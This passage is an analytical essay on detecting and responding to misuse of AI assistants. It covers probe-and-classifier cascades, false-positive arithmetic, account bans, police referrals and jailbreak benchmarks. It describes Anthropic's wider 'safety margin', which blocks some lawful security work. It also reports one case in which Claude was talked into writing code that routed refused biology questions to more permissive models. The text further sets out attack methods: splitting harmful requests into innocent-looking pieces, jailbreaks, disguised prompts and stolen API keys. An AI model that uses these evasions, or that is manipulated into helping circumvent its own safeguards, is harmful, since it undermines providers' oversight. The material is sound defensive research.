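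Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that answered all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme found no such method for the version with two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Out of ten million requests, the final system would send 550,000 to the second stage and refuse 5,000. If real misuse is as rare as in the invented example, nearly all of those refusals would be mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues report how many requests the system refused, but not how many of the refusals were wrong.

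The results suggest that pairing a probe with a classifier makes the errors of the two stages more independent. The probe and the classifier agreed less about which attacks were suspicious than two ordinary classifiers did, probably because the probe works from different information. Together, they let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, whereas combining two classifiers helped only a little.

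### When the input changes

A probe learns from examples and can fail badly on text unlike them. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, attacks that build up over several turns, and disguised requests.

| Error | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
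|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
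| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence has almost no effect when hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens surround it. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average.

Taking the highest score risks false alarms instead, because a long prompt has many more chances to trigger one. One design caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

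The selected probe did about as well overall as the much more expensive language models, but it missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt. The false-positive rates are so high that the probe needs a second stage. At a rate of 0.7%, ten million ordinary requests would produce 70,000 false flags.

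Google's cascade differs a little from Anthropic's. It treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is very low and as an attack if the score is very high, and it sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When the cascade passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its overall error was lower than that of Flash alone. The researchers estimate that such a combination can cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The uncertainty ranges for the two error rates overlap, so the saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Google has used the findings to put probes into the public version of Gemini.

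### Many chances to catch one attacker

A monitor that catches each harmful request 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of catching someone who makes 50 of them, if its misses are independent.

Repeated requests also raise the chance that an innocent user is flagged. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request, a customer who makes 50 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of getting at least one flag. After 1,000 requests, the chance is 63%, so a provider that investigated every flagged account would investigate most of its busiest customers.

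The provider can wait for a second flag before investigating. Over 50 requests, this lowers the innocent customer's chance of being investigated from 5% to about 0.1%. It also lowers the attacker's chance of being caught from 92% to 72%, which may well be a good trade. Customers who send more requests will collect more false flags, so the number of flags needed to start an investigation should rise with the number of requests an account has made.

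None of this helps against an attacker whose disguise hides every request. Suppose half of all attackers have such a disguise, while the others face a 10% chance of detection on each request. The monitor still catches 5% of harmful requests on average, but it finds only about half of the attackers, whether they each make 50 requests or 500. If every attacker faced a 5% chance of detection on each request, it would find 92% of them within 50 requests.

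The overall share of harmful requests caught doesn't show whether a monitor always misses certain methods of attack. It would be more useful to group the test results by method and count how many methods never set off the monitor. A second monitor helps if it catches some of the methods that the first always misses, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a different kind of classifier.

### Misuse split into harmless-looking requests

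Some misuse consists of requests that really are harmless individually. Brown and colleagues, in a paper first titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, cite people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model at each step, for example to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same things, so the fraud becomes visible only when somebody compares the requests and notices, for example, that one person is applying under several names.

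To measure how much this helps an attacker, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a well-guarded model refuses and a weak, unguarded one can't answer. They had a model generate 4,800 candidates from an existing set of questions about hazardous subjects. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to answer it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

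GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused them. When an attacker split the questions up and had a weak model combine the answers, the figure rose to about 51%. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 19%. These were multiple-choice questions, so the results show that splitting can recover knowledge a model would otherwise withhold, but not that anyone could complete a real project this way.

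Split requests were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured the chance that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, ranked a harmful request above a harmless one (the area under the curve, or AUC). Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 71% on jailbreaks and 60% on split requests. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 89% and 76%.

Account-level monitoring, which judges a user's requests together, raised the best AUC to 86%. AUC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, but a provider has to choose one. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 86% would catch about 60% of harmful users at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only about 6% at a rate of 0.1%. Brown and colleagues don't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so readers can't tell from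 their results how the monitor would perform on a service with millions of customers.

Misuse is even harder to detect when an account is also used for harmless requests. A monitor that reads only a user's latest requests loses the early ones as new ones arrive. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead avoids this. Even then, more of the monitor's flags were wrong as the share of harmless requests in an account's history grew.

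### Tests on whole conversations

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a stated false-positive rate. The benchmark has about 6,200 artificial conversations in which an assistant uses tools such as email and web search. In some of the harmful conversations, the user splits a bad project into innocent-looking steps. Others contain prompt injection attacks, in which the user is innocent and the harmful instruction is hidden in something the assistant reads, such as an email.

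The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table gives the recall of three of them at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitoring model.

| What the monitor judges | Split requests | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest message, alone | 78% | 82% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | No usable threshold |
| The assistant's latest action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 99.7% |

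The second monitor did so badly on prompt injection because every conversation in that part of the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, so a monitor that bases its score on the text gives them all a high score. In the harmless conversations the assistant ignores the instruction, so a monitor can distinguish them from the harmful ones by checking what the assistant does.

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps detect split requests, but it takes more computation. A monitor that rereads everything after each of 30 equally long messages processes 465 messages' worth of text, compared with 30 for one that reads each message once. However, even a small model can perform well. Monitors that read the whole conversation had an AUC of at least 90% on split requests with a model of only two billion parameters.

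The main reason for caution is the 10% false-positive rate, which would produce a million false flags on ten million conversations. Pramod and colleagues write that most of their monitors have a usable threshold when the false-positive limit is 10%. At a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold with Gemma 4.

The cause is that the monitors often gave harmless conversations the highest score. Four of the configurations did this for between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations in the part of the benchmark with split requests. No threshold can separate a harmless conversation scored 10 out of 10 from a harmful one with the same score, so a provider using such a monitor must flag both or flag nothing. Asking the monitor for finer scores might help, if it can tell the two apart.

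The benchmark does not use the F1 score, a common summary measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. In a test where half the conversations are harmful, a monitor with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 10% has an F1 score of 92%, and about 90% of its flags are correct. If only 10 conversations in ten million are harmful, about one in 100,000 of the same monitor's flags is correct and its F1 score is close to zero. A high F1 score on a balanced test is therefore almost no guide to how a monitor would perform in use.

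Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. One monitoring model used its entire output allowance on reasoning before it reached a score, and the software recorded the lowest score each time. Its AUC was 50%, the same as guessing, but rose to 97% with reasoning switched off. The researchers suggest counting how many different scores a monitor gives, which fell from 303 to 10 during this failure. A provider could run that check every day without knowing which conversations were harmful.

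All the conversations are artificial, and one model wrote nearly everything except the users' requests and the recorded openings of the prompt-injection cases. Pramod and colleagues add that good scores don't show how a monitor would perform against a deliberate adversary.

### Flags that come early, and requests the assistant refused

A monitor that blocks has to act at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as well timed if it falls between the first commitment to something harmful and the step that carries out the attacker's goal. In one 72-message conversation from the benchmark, the assistant drafts a phishing email early on, commits to sending it about a third of the way through, and sends the stolen data to the attacker near the end.

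By this measure, even the best monitor with Gemma 4 was on time in only about half of the conversations with split requests. Most of the other flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags: 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no harmful content behind it. An early flag like this is not a problem for someone searching stored records, since it still leads to the right conversation. It matters more for blocking, because the user may still turn out to be doing something lawful at that stage.

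The benchmark also includes copies of 548 of the harmful conversations, each changed to end with the assistant refusing just before its first harmful step. Monitors that judged the assistant's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies on most models. The monitor that judged the whole conversation flagged at least 82% on nearly all models, and usually gave the refusal itself a score of 8 or more out of 10.

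Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the assistant did nothing harmful. That makes sense if the monitor's job is to interrupt harmful actions. But a provider looking for dangerous customers may want to find refused attempts, and the users in this test were pursuing harmful goals. The practical solution is to record whether the assistant complied, so that reviewers can start with the cases where the user got what they asked for and treat refusals as weaker evidence about the account.

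### The safety margin

Every monitor needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Allowing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed case, *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful block, *C*<sub>block</sub>. Blocking is the better choice when

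*p* > *C*<sub>block</sub> / (*C*<sub>block</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

If allowing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 requests just above that threshold will be harmless.

Anthropic uses a threshold of this kind to set its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, two of which are "dual use", meaning that both attackers and defenders do this kind of work.

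| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

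Some lawful users lose Fable 5's help as a result. A penetration tester whose client has hired her to break into its systems loses it because of a deliberate policy. A programmer debugging a login page may lose it because the request falls inside the margin. Anthropic gives no figure for either group, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra protection is worth the lost work. Much of that work is defensive, and blocking it could leave some software flaws unfixed for longer.

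When Google's researchers set the thresholds for their probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as missed attacks, and 25 times as much as false alarms on harmless security questions. This protects most customers from false alarms, but people who work in security get more of them. A single false-positive rate for all traffic would hide this difference, because security questions are a small part of the total.

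A cascade makes it easier to choose a threshold, since a provider can set a low one for sending a request to the second stage and a higher one for blocking it. The provider could also allow a low-risk request but record the flag, then review the account if it collects several more. Someone who scans one public server is probably doing their job, but the account deserves a closer look if it goes on to scan hundreds of hospitals and then asks about ransomware. Waiting for more flags works only where a single answer does little damage.

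## What happens after misuse is detected?

A reviewer who confirms that an account is being used to scan hospital networks and ask about ransomware must then decide how to respond. The options range from a warning, which has almost no consequences for the attacker, to a police report, which could lead to prison.

| Response | What it costs the attacker | When it has to come |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A moment's worry | While the user is still deciding whether to go on |
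| Weaker model | The difference in ability between the two models | Before the answer |
| Suspension | Hours or days without the account | Before the attack succeeds, sometimes within an hour or two |
| Ban | The time and money it takes to get back in | Before the attacker has what they need |
| Repair of the safeguard | A search for a new method, for everyone who used the old one | Before the method spreads |
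| Notice to other providers | Accounts at other companies | Before the attacker settles in elsewhere |
| Report to the police | A risk of arrest | Before anyone gets hurt |

### Warnings, weaker models and suspensions

Warnings work best on curious users and on customers who didn't know the rules. They also reveal to a determined attacker which request the provider detected, so one that is still investigating an account may prefer to delay the warning.

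Moving the user to a weaker model does more to limit misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a researcher who spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's biology classifiers confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class of models. The company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model would have. This is Anthropic's own estimate, which it will need to redo whenever its weakest models improve.

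A fallback model is a useful safeguard only if it is bad at the task. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model by training on its answers. Anthropic observed them give up and switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Suspensions are for cases where the provider has very little time to act. In one intrusion by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, the attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who read the flag the next morning would have been too late to stop the takeover.

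A provider can easily reverse a suspension, so it can let software suspend an account before anyone reviews it. Under the earlier rule for blocking requests, if missing an attacker is 99 times as bad as suspending an innocent customer, the provider should suspend any account with more than a 1% chance of belonging to an attacker. If a wrongful ban does 20 times as much damage as a wrongful suspension, the threshold for a ban is about 17%.

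### How to test a ban

A banned attacker has to spend time or money to get back in. Clymer and colleagues would measure this burden separately from the other safeguards, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the test results would be more erratic.

In their main evaluation, therefore, the developer doesn't ban anyone. It tells red-teamers when the system would have banned them and adds the time penalty mentioned earlier, so they have a reason to avoid suspicion, as a real attacker would.

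A separate red team measures the penalty by trying to get past the identity check and regain access. Its members can't break the law, so experts adjust the result for illegal methods that a criminal might use. The developer has to run this test only once for each set of identity checks, and may be able to rely on existing studies.

Clymer and colleagues give no measured times for regaining access. Suppose a red-teamer takes 40 hours to get the 80 answers a project needs, and would have lost three accounts in that time. The last column of the table applies the total to the earlier invented project, which takes eight weeks with an unguarded assistant. It assumes a 40-hour week.

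| Time to regain access | Hours added by three bans | Total hours of evasion | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 0 | 40 | 10% |
| 30 minutes each time | 1.5 | 41.5 | 10% |
| 12 hours each time | 36 | 76 | 18% |
| 12 hours, then 20, then 40 | 72 | 112 | 25% |

Three bans nearly double the attacker's time if each adds 12 hours. But if a reseller can supply a new account in 30 minutes, even ten bans add only five hours. In that case, the provider would gain more by making accounts harder to replace than by catching the attacker more often.

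The test could easily overstate how much a ban sets an attacker back. If the second team starts from nothing each time, its result will be too high for an attacker who keeps spare accounts, so the team should be free to stockpile them too. A three-day wait for a new account is also less of a setback than three days of work, because the attacker can spend the wait on other parts of the plan.

### Attackers who came back

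Anthropic's report gives some idea of how long real bans last. Four of its cases show the range.

| Case | How Anthropic noticed | How long it had run | Response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform serving chikungunya researchers | A classifier blocked a grant application | Unknown | Bans, action against the relay networks, notice to other AI companies and governments | Operator back within days |
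| Bird-flu researcher | Unknown | Several weeks | Ban | Unknown |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Several sessions | Ban, new detection of similar behaviour | Unknown |
| Alibaba's copying of Claude's reasoning | Unknown | At least May to July 2026 | Ban on nearly 5,000 accounts | Traffic quickly moved to other accounts |

In the chikungunya case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier blocked every exchange about it. Anthropic investigated anyway, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of the requests.

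Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. Within weeks the operator was developing the platform again, using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention terms. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its results. Anthropic had blocked the original request, but its ban on the platform delayed the operator by only a few days.

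A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the finished system, which runs locally on other models. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

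### Identity checks and vetted access

Stricter identity checks could make bans harder to evade. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require the user to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it misses attackers who avoid suspicion.

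Raising the price of an account mainly affects small operators. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce fake political news. With the $100 deposit from the earlier example, losing them all would have cost $2,900, which might well have ended the project. Alibaba would have lost almost $500,000 on its nearly 5,000 banned accounts, which a company of its size could easily afford.

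Deposits and identity checks don't stop someone who uses a stolen account, because the rightful owner has already paid the deposit and passed the check. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use an account. The campaign got into at least 14 of its 42 targets. In another case, a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks.

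If the account's key was stolen, banning the account would punish the victim. The provider instead needs to notice that use of the account has changed, cancel the key and warn its owner. The owner may notice first, when the bill arrives.

Vetted access is a stricter form of identity check for people whose work requires help that the provider normally blocks. Clymer and colleagues give the example of university virologists, who would lose access if they broke the terms. The same approach could work for penetration testers.

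Anthropic now argues that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. It bases this partly on the case of two researchers who used Claude to work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, so it let most of the researchers' requests through, as intended. They were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A classifier can't reliably detect a user's intent from such requests, so Anthropic wants to consider the customer and their institution as well.

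However, knowing a researcher's institution may not be enough to tell whether the research is legitimate. The bird-flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. When the company searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Scientists may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed their research was basic or defensive.

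Anthropic reports that some groups also try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to get a Claude model before its release. A stolen login from a vetted laboratory could be worth far more than an ordinary one, so a provider should monitor vetted accounts at least as closely as other accounts.

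The main advantage of vetting is probably that it makes a banned account harder to replace. A banned scientist would need another laboratory to vouch for them, which is harder to get than the new anonymous account a fraudster can buy.

### Repairing the safeguard

Repairing a safeguard affects everyone who relies on the same method of misuse, including people the provider has never noticed, while a ban affects only one customer. After studying accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous attackers and extended its probes to cover the warning signs it had found. It has also added classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

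A red-team test can make the daily safeguard updates that Clymer and colleagues propose look weaker than they are, because a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning could collect every answer before the next update. In their example, a real attacker can't use more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests. A red-teamer who needs 80 answers then has to get past 26 updates.

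Red-teamers may find so few jailbreaks that the developer has little chance to test its fixes. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers, so that the developer gets several tests from each one found.

Attackers also adapt to defenses. The operator of the chikungunya platform used an automated test to check that prompts Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model instead. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, and to keep changing it until no product could. The group was evading antivirus software, but attackers could use the same approach against an assistant's safeguards. If the provider updated those safeguards once a day, each new method would work for most of a day.

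Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the same person split the work into smaller tasks. Fixing that inconsistency requires better account-level monitoring.

### Telling other providers

Anthropic discovered the Kenyan case because OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then found an account producing batches of 50 posts that praised a government minister and attacked the opposition, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary Kenyans. The posts apparently reached no real audience.

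Some schemes are hard for a single AI company to recognize on its own. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, in conversations with at least 25,000 real users over two weeks. It used other companies' models to create pictures and suggest replies for its paid human staff. The instructions Claude received looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, with no sign of the fraud. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

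Sharing information is most useful when it is about something several attackers use. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a warning about the proxy service behind those accounts could disrupt all three.

If an attacker's software sends a refused request straight to a competitor's model, a warning to that competitor will arrive too late to stop it. The warning helps only if the competitor uses it to find and close the attacker's accounts, and even then an attacker with spare accounts there will lose little.

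### When to tell the police

A police report is the most serious response available, but it works only where the police can reach the suspect, so a named customer in Canada has much more to fear from it than a weapons engineer in northern Yemen does.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of its violent content. The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police then, but decided the account didn't meet its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack.

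Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible. It can now refer a user who poses a serious enough risk even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

Nobody can know whether a report eight months earlier would have prevented the attack, but the case shows why banning a user isn't always enough. Closing the account at least stops the assistant from helping someone do harm. But a user who has revealed a plan that doesn't depend on the assistant can still pursue it after a ban, and the provider may lose its only means of seeing it.

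Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police also means reporting more people who are no danger. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the owners will later attack someone. A strict rule leads to 50 police reports and identifies one of the five. A looser rule leads to 2,000 reports and identifies four. For each additional attacker identified, the police receive about 650 more reports about people who were no danger. These numbers are invented, but real attackers are rare enough that most reports under a loose rule would probably be mistaken.

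Some of those people would be novelists, and others would be in distress and talking to an assistant because they had nobody else. A visit from armed police could do them real harm. When the danger isn't immediate, a provider can reduce mistakes by having trained staff read the whole account before deciding. If a user names a school and says "tomorrow", the staff have hours at most, and the provider needs to know in advance which police force to call.

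### What threat reports can't show

Most of the evidence about these responses comes from the providers, who can describe only the misuse that somebody noticed. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had identified these accounts.

Two-thirds of the banned accounts (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure may reflect what Anthropic's monitors catch as much as what attackers do. Suppose equal numbers of people use an assistant to write malware and to research their targets, and the provider catches half of the malware writers but only a tenth of the others. Malware writers would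 then make up 83% of its bans.

Reports from different companies are also hard to compare. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. That doesn't mean OpenAI had less misuse than Anthropic, because a network can contain any number of accounts, and Alibaba's campaign alone used thousands.

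Nimmo and colleagues found that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, but weren't gaining new offensive abilities from it. A year later, Anthropic also found familiar methods, but described individuals running campaigns that would once have required a team. The difference could be due to better models, or to Anthropic choosing its most notable and novel cases, which it says aren't typical.

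In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity specialist David Stiefel found it most encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the misuse it described, and had used it to improve its safeguards. But a report on disrupted misuse would be unlikely to include cases that Anthropic missed or failed to stop. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the attacker. Such bans can do little to stop an attacker, as the chikungunya operator's quick return shows.

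The harm that a ban prevents is even harder to measure. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The ban may have prevented it, the group may have failed for other reasons, or it may still succeed using its own toolkit.

A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing what different detection methods find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists several ways the company finds misuse, including its own detection tools and tips from partners. Suppose the tools find 600 harmful accounts in a year, and tips lead to 100, including 60 that the tools had already found. This suggests that the tools catch about 60% of harmful accounts, so there are about 1,000 in total. The two methods together found 640, so the provider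 missed about 360. The true number would be higher if some attackers are good at avoiding both methods.

Planting test accounts would give a more direct answer. The provider could hire outsiders to behave like attackers on the live service, without telling the staff who monitor it. If the staff banned 30 of 100 such accounts within a week, the provider would know what share it catches and how quickly, at least for attackers who behave like the testers.

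## What does a high score on catching plain violations show?

Hiring people to pose as attackers on a live service is slow and expensive. It is much cheaper to send the system a few hundred baseline violations, which are plainly harmful, undisguised requests, and count how many it stops. A provider that quotes a 99% score on this test might mean that the system stops careless misuse, that it resists a determined attacker, or that little risk remains.

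A high score is direct evidence only about careless misuse, and only if the test requests resemble what people really ask. To claim resistance to a determined attacker, the provider also needs results from skilled people who attacked the same system and adapted their methods as they went. To claim that little risk remains, it needs estimates of how many people are trying to misuse the assistant, how much it would help them and how much damage a successful attempt would do.

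### How plain requests can hide disguised ones

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of harmful attempts are plain violations, and a monitor catches 99% of those but only 20% of disguised ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it catches about 940 of the 950 plain ones and 10 of the 50 disguised ones. Its overall recall is about 95%, even though it misses 40 of the 50 disguised attempts.

The overall figure also changes with the traffic, even if the monitor stays the same.

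| Share of attempts that are plain | Overall recall | Plain attempts missed per 1,000 | Disguised attempts missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 10 | 8 |
| 95% | 95% | 10 | 40 |
| 80% | 83% | 8 | 160 |
| 50% | 60% | 5 | 400 |

A provider that deters its careless users would move down this table, because its overall recall would fall even though it had prevented some misuse and its monitor was no worse.

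The overall figure is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. If 95% of attempts are plain, raising recall on plain violations from 99% to 100% improves the overall figure by about one percentage point, and so does raising recall on disguised attempts from 20% to 40%. But someone who bothers to disguise a request is more likely to have a plan, so the second improvement is probably worth much more. Providers should report the two rates separately.

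### The same models with and without attacks

FAR.AI ran both kinds of test on the four models in its *AI Security Leaderboard*. For the baseline, it sent each model 360 harmful requests with no jailbreak, ten times each, to imitate someone who keeps repeating a question until the model answers. A model failed a request if it gave at least one harmful answer in the ten tries. This is strict, because a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would fail nearly 10% of requests if the tries were independent.

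Half of the requests make their harmful purpose obvious. The other half ask for technical information that has little legitimate use, without mentioning a purpose.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on 180 openly harmful requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures on 180 technical requests | 0 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Universal jailbreaks found by the expert | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |

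GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each stopped 359 of 360 baseline requests (99.7%), but only Gemini's safeguards failed under attack. If FAR.AI had tested only the openly harmful requests, all four models would have scored 100%.

The baseline still has some value. Grok 4.5 did worst both with and without attacks, and a model that answers dangerous questions when people simply repeat them has an obvious problem. Grok's failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the requests. When FAR.AI asked it to classify the 360 requests, it labelled 359 as harmful or blocked them, including at least 14 of the 15 it had answered.

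The baseline runs contain a better clue to how the models would do under attack. FAR.AI recorded how often each provider's API rejected a request before the model generated anything. Anthropic's API rejected every request to Fable 5. Google's rejected nearly all the biology requests to Gemini but hardly any in the other four domains, where blocking requests depended mostly on Gemini's own refusals.

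The study covers 20 combinations of model and domain. In nine of them, the API rejected at least 80% of the plain requests, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any of the nine. It found universal jailbreaks in eight of the other eleven. The three exceptions were all on GPT-5.6 Sol, so early blocking isn't the only defence that works. The study tested only four models, so this pattern could be partly due to chance or to other differences between the providers. But it suggests that a provider should report which layer stopped each request as well as how many requests it stopped.

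### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops shared tests for AI systems, has made the difference between ordinary and attacked scores its main measure. The latest results come from Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, who tested eight models with downloadable weights. They sent each model 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories, and then sent versions of the same prompts altered by known jailbreaks. They define the result as follows:

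Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

Across all the models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The categories differed widely.

| Category | Unsafe without attacks | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
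| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Without attacks, the models were 13 times as likely to give an unsafe answer about sexual content as about violent crime. Under attack, the two rates were almost the same. Unsafe answers increased most in the categories where the models had done best, which Maple and colleagues attribute to those categories having the most refusals to get past. The best baseline scores also depend on very few unsafe answers. Eight models each answered 24 prompts per category, which makes 192 answers, so an unsafe rate of 1.56% is three answers.

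The average gap describes individual models poorly. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these larger models may have recognized the attack or failed to understand the altered prompt, or that the grader may have failed to understand the answers. A model can also improve its score by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

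Averaging over attacks also makes the models look more resistant than they would be to a determined attacker, who would soon drop the weak attacks. The two most effective categories of attack drew unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, while four others did so only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

The 11.08% baseline comes from prompts that MLCommons selected using earlier test results, so it doesn't estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use. MLCommons tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. It then ranked these by how many systems had answered safely, and reviewers picked from the top 75 in each category. The resulting prompts are ones that most systems answer safely but some don't. They are good for measuring the effect of an attack, but a random sample of harmful requests could give a much higher or lower baseline.

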